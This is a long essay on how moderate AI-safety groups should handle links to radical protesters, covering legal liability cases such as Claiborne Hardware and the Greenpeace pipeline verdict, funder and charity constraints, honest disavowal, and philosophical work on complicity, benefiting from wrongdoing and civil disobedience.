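In 1966, Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to press for racial equality, with the NAACP's backing. Most shopped elsewhere, but a few people enforced the boycott by throwing bricks or firing at houses. Charles Evers, the NAACP's field secretary in the state, warned in a speech that people caught in the "racist stores" would get their necks broken.

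The merchants sued. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, the trial judge heard 144 witnesses over eight months and held 130 defendants liable. Their liability was joint and several, so the merchants could try to collect the full sum, about $1.25 million, from any one defendant, most obviously the NAACP.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). It held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful boycott, and that the merchants could recover only the losses that unlawful conduct had caused. Belonging to a group whose other members were violent did not make someone liable unless the group itself had unlawful aims and that person specifically intended to further them. Evers's speeches had neither incited violence nor specifically authorised it. No court had found that the NAACP authorised him or anyone else to commit violence, or that it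 later adopted the violence as its own.

A group risks liability if it authorises, directs or ratifies unlawful acts. If Halt blocks an AI company's entrance, the imaginary Safety Forum owes the company no damages merely for wanting the same law or knowing the same people. It might owe substantial damages if it chose the date and asked Halt to keep the doors shut until noon. Later calling the blockade brave is probably not ratification, but the company's lawyers would use the remark as evidence.

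The Supreme Court also mentioned "apparent" authority, which matters to loosely run groups. A volunteer who runs the Forum's chat server and speaks for it at rallies may seem to have its permission for whatever he organises, even if the board never gave any. Publicly removing someone's title can therefore help a group legally as well as protect its reputation.

Federations also get some protection. In *Tsilimos v. NAACP* (1988), a Georgia court applied *Claiborne Hardware* to a national organisation and its local branch. It repeated Justice William Douglas's warning, from a 1966 dissent, that equating a national body's liability with its branch's, without proof that the national body authorised or ratified the misconduct, "could ultimately destroy it". Douglas also observed that the NAACP had not ratified its branch's conduct even by doing nothing over a long period. This suggests that a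 national body might have a weaker defence if it watched its own chapter break the law for years. It doesn't give the Forum reason to fear being sued for silence about Halt, which is not a chapter of any organisation.

The limits of this protection are disputed. In 2016, someone at a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, threw an object that badly injured a police officer. The officer sued DeRay Mckesson, an activist he said had organised the protest, arguing that leading people onto a highway made violence foreseeable. Nobody claimed that Mckesson threw anything or told anyone to. A federal appeals court twice let the case go forward before a trial judge ruled for Mckesson in 2024. A moderate group that helped plan a peaceful blockade could face the same argument if a stranger in the crowd attacked a guard.

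### Greenpeace and the pipeline

In the best-known current case, Energy Transfer, the developer of the Dakota Access oil pipeline, sued three Greenpeace organisations over the 2016 and 2017 protests against the pipeline near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota. Its lawyers told the jury that Greenpeace had paid and trained protesters and sent lockboxes, which people use to chain themselves to equipment. Greenpeace says that its part was small and that Indigenous people led the protests. When it announced its appeal, Greenpeace (2026) accused the company of trying to rewrite history "by erasing the leadership of Indigenous water protectors".

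In early 2025, a jury in Morton County ordered Greenpeace to pay about $667 million. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) lists two main grounds for the verdict, that Greenpeace incited illegal acts against the pipeline company and that it published false statements that harmed the company's reputation. Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million. On 2 November 2026, he refused a new trial, and Greenpeace will appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

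On paper, the verdict is compatible with *Claiborne Hardware*, because the jury blamed Greenpeace for what it did and said, not for associating with lawbreakers. Greenpeace disputes the facts and says the jury instructions and verdict form contained major errors. Gion left those alleged errors to the appeal. The Supreme Court overturned the Mississippi judgment after an even longer trial, so the $345 million judgment may not survive the appeal.

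Greenpeace also argued that the jury pool was biased. Many people in Morton County have bad memories of the protests, the local economy depends on energy companies, and residents had received mailers criticizing the protests before the trial. Gion disagreed, noting that every juror had sworn to be impartial. If Greenpeace is right, though, the association effect also influenced the jury, and a jury's mistake about who did what does far more harm than the loss of a few points of public support.

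Winning in court can take many years. The NAACP waited nearly 13 years from the merchants' lawsuit to the Supreme Court's decision. Energy Transfer first sued Greenpeace in 2017, and after a federal judge dismissed that case, the company sued again in state court. Greenpeace International has responded by suing the company in the Netherlands, accusing it of using American courts to attack its critics. *Greenpeace’s Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the Dutch case was still moving forward in June. But according to KFGO, Gion ordered Greenpeace International in August to withdraw any claim in that case that the North Dakota lawsuit lacks a legal foundation, and barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict.

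A company that wants compensation also has to sue someone who can pay. Halt may own little of value, while the Forum has a bank account, an office and perhaps an insurer. This makes the more respectable group the better target for a lawsuit, even if it played a much smaller part.

The second ground of the verdict is the relevant one for harsh speech. A moderate group isn't liable for an ally's insult, and American courts treat most name-calling as opinion. But if the Forum signs a joint letter that falsely accuses a company of hiding a failed safety test, the Forum has made that accusation too. Greenpeace International says its only involvement in the pipeline dispute was signing an open letter with hundreds of other organisations.

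### What a charity may not plan

Many American AI safety groups are charities, so they pay no income tax on donations and their donors can deduct their gifts. In 1975, the Internal Revenue Service refused charitable status to an antiwar organisation whose main activity was sponsoring protests at which it urged people to break local laws. Although the lawbreaking was nonviolent and the aim was peace, the agency reasoned that charity law has never allowed an illegal purpose.

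A charity therefore may not plan or sponsor a blockade, even one too brief to prompt a lawsuit. The Forum could not buy Halt's chains or urge its own volunteers to join. The 1975 ruling concerned an organisation's main activity, so the Forum might keep its status if it helped with a single blockade, but few boards would take that risk. The Forum may still argue that the blockade was justified. It may also help pay for lawyers after the arrests, since defending accused people is ordinary charitable work. Promising to pay before the blockade is riskier, because the promise could look like encouragement.

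Planning protests can be far more dangerous in Britain. In July 2024, an English court imprisoned five Just Stop Oil activists for conspiring to cause a public nuisance by recruiting people for the M25 protests. Roger Hallam, who described his part as giving a talk on civil disobedience, got five years. An appeal court later cut his sentence to four. The main evidence was a Zoom call that a journalist from *The Sun* had joined under false pretences, and the recording went to the police. A moderate who had joined the call only to hear the radicals' plans would also have been on the recording.

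### Funders who need not give reasons

A funder can turn a group away without proving anything against it. During the argument over PauseAI's break with the leaders of PauseAI US, one commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a major AI safety funder, had blocked all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, explicitly including jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. According to the commenter, SFF had more or less told PauseAI that this was why it could not have money, and anger at PauseAI US was a large part of the background.

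The published statements of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) neither confirm nor refute this. Its general instructions for the 2026 grant rounds contain no rule about calls for violence. SFF invites "policy advocacy" from climate groups and "legislative advocacy" from animal welfare groups, so it cannot object to advocacy as such, though it might treat advocacy about AI differently. A rule might appear in the separate guidance on priorities from Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, or reviewers might apply one that isn't written down.

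The claim that SFF told PauseAI why it was refused funding also seems to conflict with SFF's stated policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says in its FAQ that it does not give any feedback to applicants it has not recommended for funding. Someone connected with SFF could still have explained the decision privately.

SFF's selection process would make an unwritten rule easy to apply. To be sure of consideration, an applicant needs a preliminary grant from one of SFF's selected reviewers, some of whom are anonymous. An applicant that fails at this stage doesn't learn whether the problem was its budget, its ideas or jokes made by a volunteer, so it may start distancing itself from all its allies as a precaution.

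PauseAI could hardly afford such a refusal. It told prospective donors in 2026 that it had operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023 and that its money would run out in October. SFF expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in its 2026 rounds. PauseAI's average yearly spending would be at most 1% of that total.

If a rule like the one the commenter described exists, it treats harsh speech like violence. A funder has every right to refuse money to people who call for arson. But a group that has run an open forum for years cannot vouch for every joke on it, and the groups with the most volunteers would be the most likely to fall foul of such a rule. A funder might still prefer losing a good applicant to being named in a story about a firebombing. That fear is reasonable, but a rule against actual threats that gave applicants a chance to explain would address most of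 it.

### Companies and officials

Companies can stop listening to their critics, as Amodei reportedly urged Anthropic's staff to do, and that hurts polite critics as much as rude ones. OpenAI went further in 2025, when Elon Musk was suing it. It subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it and that it suspected of ties to Musk, including Encode, which lobbies for AI safety laws. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind its critics. Encode had not blocked any doors, and it denied that Musk funded it. Even a lawful group may have to hand over its correspondence because a company suspects it of ties to an opponent.

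After the threats against OpenAI's staff and the attack on Altman's home, AI companies also have good reason to know who might turn up outside. In September 2026, Krištopaitytė reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI activists and listed activism as a "global threat".

"Monitoring" could mean reading public announcements to find out when a protest starts, as any company might, or it could mean keeping files on named people and their contacts. One news report is weak evidence for the second. But the difference matters a great deal to moderates, because a file built from contacts would link the Forum's director to Halt's organiser because of one phone call about fire exits. If security staff then decided who could enter the building, they might never learn of a public disavowal.

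In September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that directed federal investigators to examine the funders of organised political violence and told the IRS to make sure that no tax-exempt organisation was financing it "directly or indirectly". On its face, the memorandum doesn't cover peaceful blockades or angry posts. But if investigators read it broadly, they might examine an AI safety group that shared a donor with somebody accused of violence.

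### What a denial has to survive

Whether a group can credibly deny a link with radicals depends on what other people can find out. If the Forum told a reporter that it had nothing to do with Halt's blockade, the discoveries listed in the table could embarrass it. The table also lists statements the Forum could defend if they were accurate.

| Link | What somebody could find | A statement that could survive it |
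|---|---|---|
| Shared staff | The Forum's events manager used to work for Halt | "She left Halt in March and had no part in this." |
| Shared funder | One foundation lists grants to both groups | "We share a donor. None of our money went to Halt." |
| Joint past event | A photograph shows both banners at a march | "We held a lawful march together in 2024." |
| Chat logs | Two Forum volunteers discussed the blockade beforehand | "Two volunteers knew. They did not tell our staff." |
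| Court disclosure | Emails and sworn testimony reveal the phone call about fire exits | "We heard of the plan, asked for clear exits and gave no help." |

"We have no connection with Halt" fails all of these tests, even if the Forum had no part in the blockade. The statements in the last column are less comfortable to make, but a reporter who checks them will find nothing worse than what they admit. PauseAI US made a similar admission when it disclosed its 2024 protest with Kirchner.

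Court disclosure is the most dangerous of the five because it can uncover all the others. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant messages, question its staff under oath, and subpoena people who aren't parties to the case. Lying under oath is a crime, not just an embarrassment like lying to a reporter. If a group deletes messages once a lawsuit is likely, a judge may let the jury assume they were damaging, which is a further reason PauseAI was wise to stop deleting the suspect's posts.

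A simple comparison shows when a false denial would pay. Let *A* be what it costs to admit a link, *F* the cost of being caught lying about it, and *r* the chance that the truth comes out. Admitting costs *A* for certain, while lying costs *rF* on average, so lying is cheaper only if

*r* < *A*/*F*.

If admitting the links loses the Forum two points of support among officials and being caught lying loses it ten, lying loses less on average only when the chance of exposure is below 20%. Suppose each of the five discoveries in the table has a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and lying loses an average of 4.1 points, about twice as much as admitting. They are not independent, since a single subpoena might produce several. The chance of exposure is therefore lower than 41%, but the Forum may have to explain several lies at once.

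The figures are invented, but *F* should usually be much larger than *A*. A legislator's aide who hears that the Forum once marched with Halt has learned one slightly awkward fact. If she finds out that the Forum lied about it, she has to doubt everything else it told her, including its technical advice and its true denials. She may also have repeated the lie to her boss.

The Forum has reasons not to volunteer every link. A careless admission can become evidence, and listing every acquaintance in Halt would make the two groups look closer than they are and expose people who did nothing wrong. The Forum can avoid most of these problems by disclosing only the links that bear on the accusation and declining to discuss the rest, rather than denying them.

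Leaving out too much also has a downside. One reader of PauseAI's 2026 appeal for donations objected that its short note about PauseAI US was not enough, because nobody could evaluate PauseAI without understanding the American group. The reader recommended more candour while PauseAI was asking for money. PauseAI replied that the two groups' shared history was not central to an already very long post, and promised to say more. Both had a point, but PauseAI needed to convince people like this reader, and a paragraph of history would have done it little harm.

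### If opponents will blame the moderates anyway

Someone who thinks disavowal is useless could argue as follows. An AI company's lobbyist gains by linking the Forum to Halt and loses almost nothing if the link is false. If the Forum stays silent, he calls it complicit, and if it condemns the blockade, he asks why it felt the need. Either way, he mentions the two groups together again. Innocent and guilty groups issue the same denial, so a sensible listener learns nothing from it. Condemning the blockade also hurts an ally to satisfy a lobbyist who was never going to be fair. Greenpeace denied for years that it had led the protests at Standing Rock, and the jury still found against it.

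Much of this is correct, and an example can make the point about identical denials precise. Suppose an aide thinks there is a 20% chance that the Forum helped plan the blockade. An innocent group would always deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 90% of the time. After hearing the denial, she should lower her estimate only slightly, to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%.

The result changes if the statement contains details she can check. Suppose it specifies which staff member used to work for Halt, when she left and who knew about the plan, and that an hour of phone calls would expose a false statement half the time. If the calls turn up nothing false, the chance of guilt falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.80), or about 10%. All the extra improvement comes from her checking, which the Forum made possible by being specific.

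Some officials and journalists do check claims that a group has ties to radicals, because an aide has to protect her boss from embarrassment and a reporter may have to correct a false accusation. Transformer, for example, fairly reported PauseAI's condemnation of the attack on Altman's home. Courts check most thoroughly. In *Claiborne Hardware*, the NAACP escaped liability because there was no finding that it had authorised or ratified violence, although that ruling did not come until 1982.

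So it is better to write a disavowal for the aide the lobbyist will call next, who doesn't yet know whether to believe him, than for the lobbyist himself. But even she can only use the facts to correct a mistake, and the politicians who deserted Fawcett in 1912 were not mistaken about the facts.

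## Is it wrong to benefit from disruption that one rejects?

The Forum could truthfully tell the aide that it had no part in Halt's blockade and still have gained from it. Whether the gain is a moral problem depends mostly on what the Forum did to get it. A group that benefits from a blockade it neither wanted nor helped has done nothing wrong, though it may occasionally owe something to the people the blockade hurt. A group that helped to plan a wrongful blockade shares the blame in full. A group that condemns a blockade in public while welcoming it in private is lying, which is wrong even if the blockade was justified.

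### Four ways to get a meeting

Suppose the Safety Forum has spent a year asking an AI company for a meeting about safety tests without getting a reply. Halt then blocks the company's entrance for a morning. Two kitchen workers who are paid by the day can't get in and lose $300 between them. That week, the company invites the Forum to talk, and one of its managers admits that it wouldn't have without the blockade.

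| The Forum was | Before the blockade | After the blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved | It did not want a blockade and gave no help | It accepts the meeting |
| Hopeful | It heard a rumour and kept quiet because it hoped to gain | It stays silent and accepts the meeting |
| Two-faced | It gave no help | It condemns Halt in public, celebrates in private and accepts the meeting |
| Planning | It chose the date with Halt | It accepts the meeting |

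Most of the relevant philosophy assumes that somebody has acted wrongly, so suppose for now that Halt did.

### Keeping what another person's wrong has brought

The philosopher Thomas Pogge has suggested that people in rich countries have a strict duty neither to contribute to the unjust impoverishment of others nor to profit from it. Anwander (2005), in *Contributing and Benefiting*, accepts the duty not to contribute but denies that there is a similar duty not to profit. On this view, the Forum does nothing wrong by going to its meeting, since it was not involved in the disruption.

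One objection is that this excuses people who seek to profit from injustice. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* (Unterreiner 2019) summarises Avia Pasternak's argument that anyone who could refuse such a benefit but takes it anyway may owe the victims more than he gained. Her example is a firm that knowingly buys from a factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. But the firm's orders also help keep the factory running, so Anwander could condemn it for contributing to the injustice. The Forum's meeting, by contrast, does nothing to keep the company's doors shut.

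In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Butt argues that even unwilling beneficiaries of an injustice can owe its victims something. He imagines four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year. One secretly diverts the river towards her own land but bungles it, which destroys her own harvest and a neighbour's and doubles another farmer's to 400 kilos. The neighbour will die without 200 kilos of food. The fourth farmer has 700 kilos, all grown by working from dawn to dusk. Butt thinks the lucky farmer should feed the neighbour before the hard-working one has to, although neither did anything wrong. His reason is that people who condemn an injustice, but won't help to undo it because it happened to benefit them, do not fully mean what they say.

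Robert Fullinwider objected to this kind of view with a story about a driveway. Your neighbour leaves instructions for some builders, but an enemy of his swaps them, and the builders pave your drive at your neighbour's expense. It seems absurd that you should have to pay him back for work you never ordered. Butt replies that you needn't pay the full £500 it cost, but if you would happily have paid £200 for the new drive, you can give your neighbour £200 and be no worse off. So a beneficiary owes at most her own gain or the loss the wrongdoer has left unpaid, whichever is smaller.

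If the Forum values its meeting at $2,000 and Halt won't compensate the kitchen workers, then under Butt's rule the Forum would owe them the $300 they lost. If they had lost $5,000, it would owe them only $2,000, the value of the meeting. But Butt limits the duty to the automatic effects of an injustice, and an invitation that a company decided to send several days later may not count as an automatic effect.

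Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* (2014), are stricter about how much a beneficiary must give up. They imagine a man of 50 who discovers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. He did nothing wrong, but they think he must give up the cash value of what he gained, even if that is more than the victim of the bribe lost. If he can't be sure there was a bribe, he might give up a share of the gain equal to the probability that there was. With a 30% chance of a bribe and a gain of $100,000, he would give up $30,000.

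But their rule covers only gains that a wrong transfers, directly or indirectly, from its victims to someone else. Someone who escapes the smoke of a terrorist attack by going into a bar, and meets his future business partner there, can keep the fortune they make together. By this test, the Forum owes the kitchen workers nothing, because its gain, the meeting, was not taken from their wages. It could also keep any donations the publicity brought in, since the donors gave their own money freely.

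The company is a harder case. If it invited the Forum because the news coverage made its managers curious about testing, the meeting is like the fortune made in the bar. If it invited the Forum because it feared another blockade, Halt took away some of the company's freedom to choose whom to meet, and the Forum benefited. The Forum can restore that freedom without cancelling the meeting by telling the company that it had no part in the blockade, has no influence over the next one, and will not complain if the company cancels.

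Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, offer a more lenient rule, under which innocent beneficiaries have special duties to the victims only if getting and keeping the benefit sustains the harm. The Forum's meeting doesn't sustain the harm of a blockade that is already over, but it might if Halt took the meeting as proof that blockades work and planned another. That worry is much greater after violence. If the invitation came the week after a firebombing, the Forum would do well to ask for a later date, so that nobody could think the firebombing had led to the meeting.

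Refusing the meeting altogether would be a poor way to avoid complicity in the disruption. It would not compensate the kitchen workers, and the company would avoid a conversation about testing that it should have had a year earlier.

### Hoping for a wrong

The hopeful Forum did no more to help Halt than the uninvolved one, but many people will think worse of it. To explain why, Unterreiner describes two versions of an anti-smoking campaigner whose budget grows as more people die of lung cancer. One wants to end smoking and accepts the donations as a side effect. The other keeps a secret diary in which he celebrates each rise in teenage deaths because it will pay for his holiday. Their outward behavior is identical, but Unterreiner thinks only the second acts wrongly, because he takes the benefit voluntarily and mainly aims to enrich himself.

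That standard is fairly lenient towards the hopeful Forum if it wanted the meeting in order to make AI safer, and less lenient if its director wanted a raise. But Unterreiner relies on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a person to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. The hopeful Forum wanted the blockade as a means of getting the meeting.

*Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* (2016) argues that even people who cannot avoid benefiting from wrongdoing do wrong if they form certain intentions to profit and act on them. The Forum's obvious defence, that it only hoped for the disruption, therefore depends on whether that hope changed its behaviour. If the Forum would normally have phoned Halt's organiser to ask her to keep the fire exits clear, but didn't because it feared she might call the blockade off, it put its own gain ahead of other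 people's safety. If it would have stayed silent anyway, its hope reflects badly on its character but wronged nobody.

### Taking part and looking away

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) distinguishes the many ways of being involved in someone else's wrong. Lepora and Goodin's summary of the book (2017) defines complicity as an actual or potential contribution to a wrong that another person commits. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it. The Forum that planned the blockade is therefore one of the blockaders, even if none of its staff physically took part.

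Other relationships may involve no contribution to the wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, lists connivance (tacit assent), condoning (forgiving the wrong), consorting (keeping company with the wrongdoer) and contiguity (being physically close). Each becomes complicity if it encourages the wrongdoer. The hopeful Forum connived at the blockade, but it was complicit only if its silence helped, for example if Halt's members were encouraged to go ahead because they knew the Forum wouldn't object.

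The summary also gives a formula for how much blame a complicit person deserves:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility depends on how freely and knowingly the person acted, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero. Suppose the Forum quietly lets an ally know it won't object to her plan. With invented scores, the formula gives these results.

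| What the ally plans | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the company's staff | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Blocking the entrance | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Setting fire to the building | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

The same nod is far worse when it encourages arson, so a group has good reason to be much stricter about hints and jokes when violence is possible. But the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation, because it adds 0.5 for sharing the ally's purpose in every row, even though wanting a building to burn is surely worse than wanting a door blocked.

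An account based on contribution also has trouble with help that makes no difference. Suppose Halt would have chosen the same morning without the Forum. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, whether or not their part changed anything. On his view, the planning Forum is to blame for the blockade but the hopeful Forum is not, because it wanted the blockade to happen without taking part in it.

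Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), objects that people can describe their intentions to suit themselves. Kutz gives the example of Miriam, a pacifist who says she only works in the lab, though the US Defense Department pays for her research and it will probably go into weapons. Kutz replies that her work makes no sense unless she accepts the larger project, and that she can't really believe otherwise. Pauer-Studer thinks some people deceive themselves well enough to believe it. The Forum's events manager might likewise sincerely believe that she "only shared a calendar" with Halt. A better test is whether she had any sensible reason to share it apart from the blockade, and her sincerity doesn't help her if she had none.

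Donohue thinks that accounts of complicity based on contribution or intention miss some cases of silence. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* describes a board member who knows that his company is doing serious wrong and says nothing. He may have changed nothing and intended nothing, but he is complicit because his position gave him a duty to speak. Donohue bases such duties partly on a wider duty to take reasonable care that one's conduct doesn't give others false beliefs.

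The Forum does not sit on Halt's board, so it has no general duty to comment on Halt's blockades, but it does have a duty to answer if the company asks at the meeting whether it approved of this one. Donohue also rejects deliberate ignorance as an excuse. A getaway driver who avoids asking about the robbery so that she can deny knowing about it is still complicit, and a director who lends Halt a van and says "Don't tell me what it's for" is in much the same position. Donohue leaves the exact limits of the duty open, which is a weakness because a broad version would have moderates commenting on radicals constantly.

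### Speaking up when it changes nothing

The Forum's objections will not stop Halt, and the morning's blockade is over. Hill, in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1979, reprinted 1991), asks whether denouncing a serious injustice is worthwhile when it will do no good. Some people admire such a protest, while others think it is a foolish gesture by someone who wants to feel morally pure. Hill sees a point in it because it lets a person refuse to be counted among the wrongdoers. *Desert and Dissociation* goes further and treats failing to dissociate oneself from wrongdoing as a source of complicity.

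The strength of this reason depends on how close the association is. A stranger who reads about Halt in the newspaper has nothing to dissociate himself from. But the Forum shares Halt's cause, some of its volunteers know the protesters, and it has just gained a meeting because of their blockade. If the Forum thinks the blockade was wrong, it has good reason to tell the company so, even if nobody else hears.

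The complaint about purity still has some force. Hill was writing about serious injustice, and eight people who chained themselves to a door and are awaiting a court date are not obviously the powerful party. If a prosecutor could read the Forum's statement aloud at their sentencing, the Forum should ask whether it is speaking because somebody needs to know its view or because it wants to feel innocent. The Forum can usually just give its view to the people who have reason to ask for it.

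### Dirty hands

The planning Forum might admit that it did wrong but insist that it was right to do it. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) argues that both can be true, since a politician can do what is best in the circumstances and still be guilty of a moral wrong. In one of Walzer's examples, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, a good candidate wins a corrupt ward boss's votes by promising him school construction contracts. Walzer thinks that the candidate should feel guilty, and that his guilt is a sign that he is still a moral person.

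Critics reply that this is a contradiction, because he has nothing to feel guilty about if the deal was the best thing to do. Lepora and Goodin's work on humanitarian aid suggests an answer. An agency that can feed starving people only by supplying a warlord may be right to do so, but it is more honest to call this a lesser evil than to say that good intentions keep it from being an evil. The agency still owes something to the people the warlord hurts.

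The idea of dirty hands fits the Forum less well than it fits the agency. The Forum had a cleaner option, a lawful picket under its own name, and nobody elected its director to make hard choices on the public's behalf. Walzer's argument doesn't excuse the two-faced Forum either, since he thinks a politician with no morals would pretend to have clean hands. The uninvolved Forum doesn't have dirty hands at all, because it made no deal and benefited only by luck.

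### Was the blockade wrong at all?

If Halt was right to block the entrance, the Forum did not benefit from a wrong. Even helping to plan the blockade may then have been morally permissible, whether or not it was legal, and condemning the blockade might be a mistake.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and show respect for the law by accepting the penalty. He thought such protests were justified in a nearly just democracy if they met three conditions: they opposed a clear and serious injustice, such as the denial of basic liberties; ordinary appeals had failed; and not so many groups would protest at once that respect for the law broke down.

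Halt's members acted openly, hurt nobody and let the police arrest them. It is less certain that they opposed a *clear* injustice, because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Halt could reply that exposing people to a deadly risk without their consent is clearly unjust, even if the size of the risk is uncertain. That is a decent argument, but people expose each other to small risks whenever they drive, so the size of the risk still matters. Halt would also struggle to show that ordinary appeals have failed while a legislature is considering a testing law. And if it meant to stop the company's work through inconvenience rather than persuade anyone, it was not making the kind of appeal Rawls had in mind.

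Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), thinks Rawls's standard is too narrow. She defends some uncivil disobedience, which may be secret, evasive, offensive or even forceful. One of her arguments starts from the duty to rescue people in serious danger. If that duty can require a passer-by to pull a stranger out of a pond, it can sometimes require people to break a law that prevents a rescue. She still expects protesters to respect other people's basic interests, including life and bodily safety. On her view, a blockade that fails one of Rawls's conditions might be justified if the danger is real and the blockade has a reasonable chance of reducing it.

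But almost any committed movement can describe itself as a rescue, as the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue did in its name. Delmas can answer that the group's members were wrong about justice and that sincerity is not enough. That is a fair philosophical answer, but it gives the Forum little help in deciding what to say about Halt, because the dispute is over whether Halt is right about the danger.

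Reasonable people can therefore disagree about a short, open and peaceful blockade, and a moderate group may honestly say that it would not have done this but does not condemn those who did. An attack on a person falls outside Rawls's definition and Delmas's limits, so people can condemn it without first settling how dangerous AI is. Harsh speech that is lawful doesn't have to be justified by a theory of disobedience, but it can still wrong somebody. If an activist falsely accuses an engineer of hiding a failed test, and the company turns to the politer Forum with relief, the Forum can easily repair some of the harm by saying that the accusation is false.

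### The lie

Even if Delmas is right about the blockade, the two-faced Forum was still dishonest when it told the public and the company that the blockade should not have happened, because it didn't believe that. A group that followed Dobson's advice to denounce extremists while quietly encouraging them would be dishonest in the same way.

Someone can sincerely wish that Halt had stayed at home and still be glad that the company is finally talking about tests. Butt draws on a similar point by Janna Thompson, who says that people can value what they have while regretting that an injustice brought it to them. A useful test is whether the Forum would have asked Halt the night before to call the blockade off, knowing that it would lose the meeting. If so, its condemnation is sincere. If it would have hoped for the blockade to go ahead, it should not tell reporters that it is appalled.

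The lie also undermines the Forum's claim to its meeting. The company may have agreed to talk because it believed the Forum opposed blockades. If so, the Forum got the meeting partly through its own deceit, and the arguments in defense of innocent beneficiaries no longer apply to it.

Any advocacy group has reason not to lie, but an AI safety group has a special one because it asks AI companies to be honest. It asks them to publish test results that embarrass them, admit publicly the dangers they discuss in private, and keep their promises when nobody can check. If a company caught the Forum saying one thing to reporters and another to its friends, the Forum could hardly criticize the company for doing the same. The company would still owe the public its test results, though, because the Forum's hypocrisy doesn't make a model any safer.

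The Forum doesn't need to lie. Even the two-faced Forum could truthfully say, "We don't block doors, and we're glad the company is now willing to discuss testing." This would please officials less than a condemnation does. If the Forum decides that even this statement is too risky, it can decline to comment.

### When everything is at stake

Some people will find these concerns fussy. About eight billion people are alive, so a blockade that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Compared with that, a lost morning, $300 in wages and a lie to a reporter hardly seem to matter. Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can be right for a greater good. In his later work, Walzer allowed leaders to override deep moral limits in a "supreme emergency", when whole peoples face destruction, and extinction would certainly qualify if it were imminent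 enough.

Stakes do matter, but the argument assumes that the blockade helps. Suppose there is a 55% chance that it lowers the risk by one in a million and a 45% chance that it raises it by the same amount, perhaps by turning legislators against a testing law. The blockade then saves 800 lives on average. If the percentages are reversed, it causes 800 deaths on average. Raising the stakes makes both numbers bigger without showing which is correct, and the evidence on radical flanks is much too weak to tell 55% from 45%. The same uncertainty applies to lawful lobbying, but lobbying doesn't begin by definitely wronging somebody. When nobody can tell whether the blockade's distant effects are good or bad, we are left with the harms we know about, which are the kitchen workers' lost wages and the lie.

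It is also dangerous to let every group decide for itself that the emergency has arrived. Suppose 20 groups each consider a drastic act that would do harm, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is necessary. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The most confident group, which is often the most mistaken, ends up acting for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

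People whom AI safety groups oppose can use the same excuse. An AI company's chief executive may sincerely believe that humanity is doomed unless his company stays ahead of a more reckless rival. If extreme stakes excuse the Forum's lie about a blockade, they also excuse him for lying about a failed safety test.

A ban on ever trusting one's own judgement would go too far, since it would have ruled out the lunch-counter sit-ins. How far to trust it should depend on whether other people can correct the mistake if it turns out to be wrong. Protesters who sit down in a doorway, give their reasons and wait for the police leave the public free to reject their case, and the doorway is clear again within hours. But a death can't be undone, and a successful lie is hard to correct because the people who might have objected don't know there is anything to object to.

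## Does disavowal restrain radicals or isolate them?

A moderate group that wants to prevent irreversible harm also has to consider how disavowal affects the radicals. Disavowal may persuade them to stop, or it may leave them associating only with the people most willing to go further.

Promptly condemning a violent act probably discourages some people from repeating it, provided they still care what the speaker thinks. Expelling a radical can protect a group's money and reputation, but there is little evidence that it makes that person less dangerous. Most of the research is on movements that were already violent, and nobody has compared radicals whom moderates disowned with similar radicals whom they didn't.

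### Fewer radicals, or more dangerous ones

Those who think disavowal restrains radicals argue that radicals want respect, recruits and money, and get much of this from more moderate people. Suppose a member of the imaginary group Halt, which so far has only blocked doors, proposes setting fire to an AI company's van. If people he admires at the Safety Forum call arson disgraceful, and the donors who paid Halt's legal fees refuse to pay for arsonists, he will struggle to find a helper and may become discouraged.

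In the isolation account, the Forum has already cut off everyone connected with Halt, so nobody from the Forum hears his proposal or can object to it. Halt's more cautious members, who minded the break most, drift away, leaving him with two friends who no longer care what the Forum thinks.

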